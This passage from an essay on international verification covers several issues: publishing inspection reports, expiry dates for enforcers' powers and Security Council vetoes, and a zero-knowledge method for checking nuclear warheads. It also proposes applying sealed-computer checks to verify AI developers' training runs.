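A full published report on a germ laboratory or a new training method could teach others how to copy it, and a report on how inspectors discovered a hidden site could help the next cheat avoid detection. Inspectors could publish their conclusions at once and the technical details after a delay, or show the details to a panel from countries that do not trust each other. If the inspected government decides what is too sensitive to publish, it can hide a violation by calling the evidence sensitive.

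The enforcer's authority to enter buildings, read communications or use force should have an expiry date, which would limit how long it can keep these powers without consent. The ban itself should continue, because an expiry date would encourage everyone to prepare for its end.

If the enforcer's powers expire unless the Security Council renews them, any permanent member can end them with a veto. Russia did this in 2024 to the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. If the powers have no end date, any permanent member can keep them in force by vetoing a resolution to lift them, as was possible with the Council's sanctions on Iraq. Letting a two-thirds majority of members renew the powers, with no veto, would avoid both problems, though the great powers would be reluctant to agree to it.

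Legislatures may also renew such powers out of habit. In 2008 the US Congress let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, and gave the law an expiry date. It extended the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. But critics won some restrictions along the way, so the deadlines at least gave them a regular chance to bargain.

### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

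The spying in Iraq was possible because inspectors needed equipment that collected and transmitted a lot of information. Inspectors would be less useful to spies if their instruments could reveal only one fact, such as whether an object is a real nuclear warhead. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to do this.

Inspectors first need one warhead they trust is real, perhaps one they picked at random from a missile on duty. They then send a beam of neutrons through it, and later through each warhead they want to check, onto a row of detectors. The resulting picture would normally reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with a number of counts, chosen so that a real warhead brings every detector to the same total, say 1,000. Where a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through, the host loads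 700. If a fake lets 450 through at that spot, the total is 1,150 and the inspectors know something is wrong. If the warhead is real, they see only equal numbers, apart from small random differences.

The host could try to load the detectors to suit a fake warhead, so the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors to use on the trusted warhead and which on the one they are checking. A cheating host has at best a one-in-two chance of guessing their choice each time, and five rounds would catch it about 97 per cent of the time.

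Inspectors could do something similar with AI. A developer would give them a digital fingerprint of its code and data, which would show whether either had been changed without revealing their contents. A sealed computer would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and report only whether the results matched. Bostrom hopes cryptography could similarly limit surveillance of individuals by releasing only the information an official legitimately needs.

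Both sides would have to trust the sealed computer. The inspectors would worry that the host had tampered with it, and the host would worry that it contained a hidden transmitter. The inspectors could bring ten identical machines, let the host choose five to take apart, and then use the rest. If only one of the ten had a transmitter, the host would have an even chance of picking it, and if several did, the host would probably pick at least one. The host would still have to recognise the transmitter. By Ekeus's account, Iraqi technicians regularly dismantled the relay stations, and if Gellman's sources were right, they missed the antennas. A small country might reasonably ask a more capable one to examine the machines for it, preferably a rival of whoever built them.

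These methods check only the warheads and computers that the host chooses to present, so a secret data centre would escape them.
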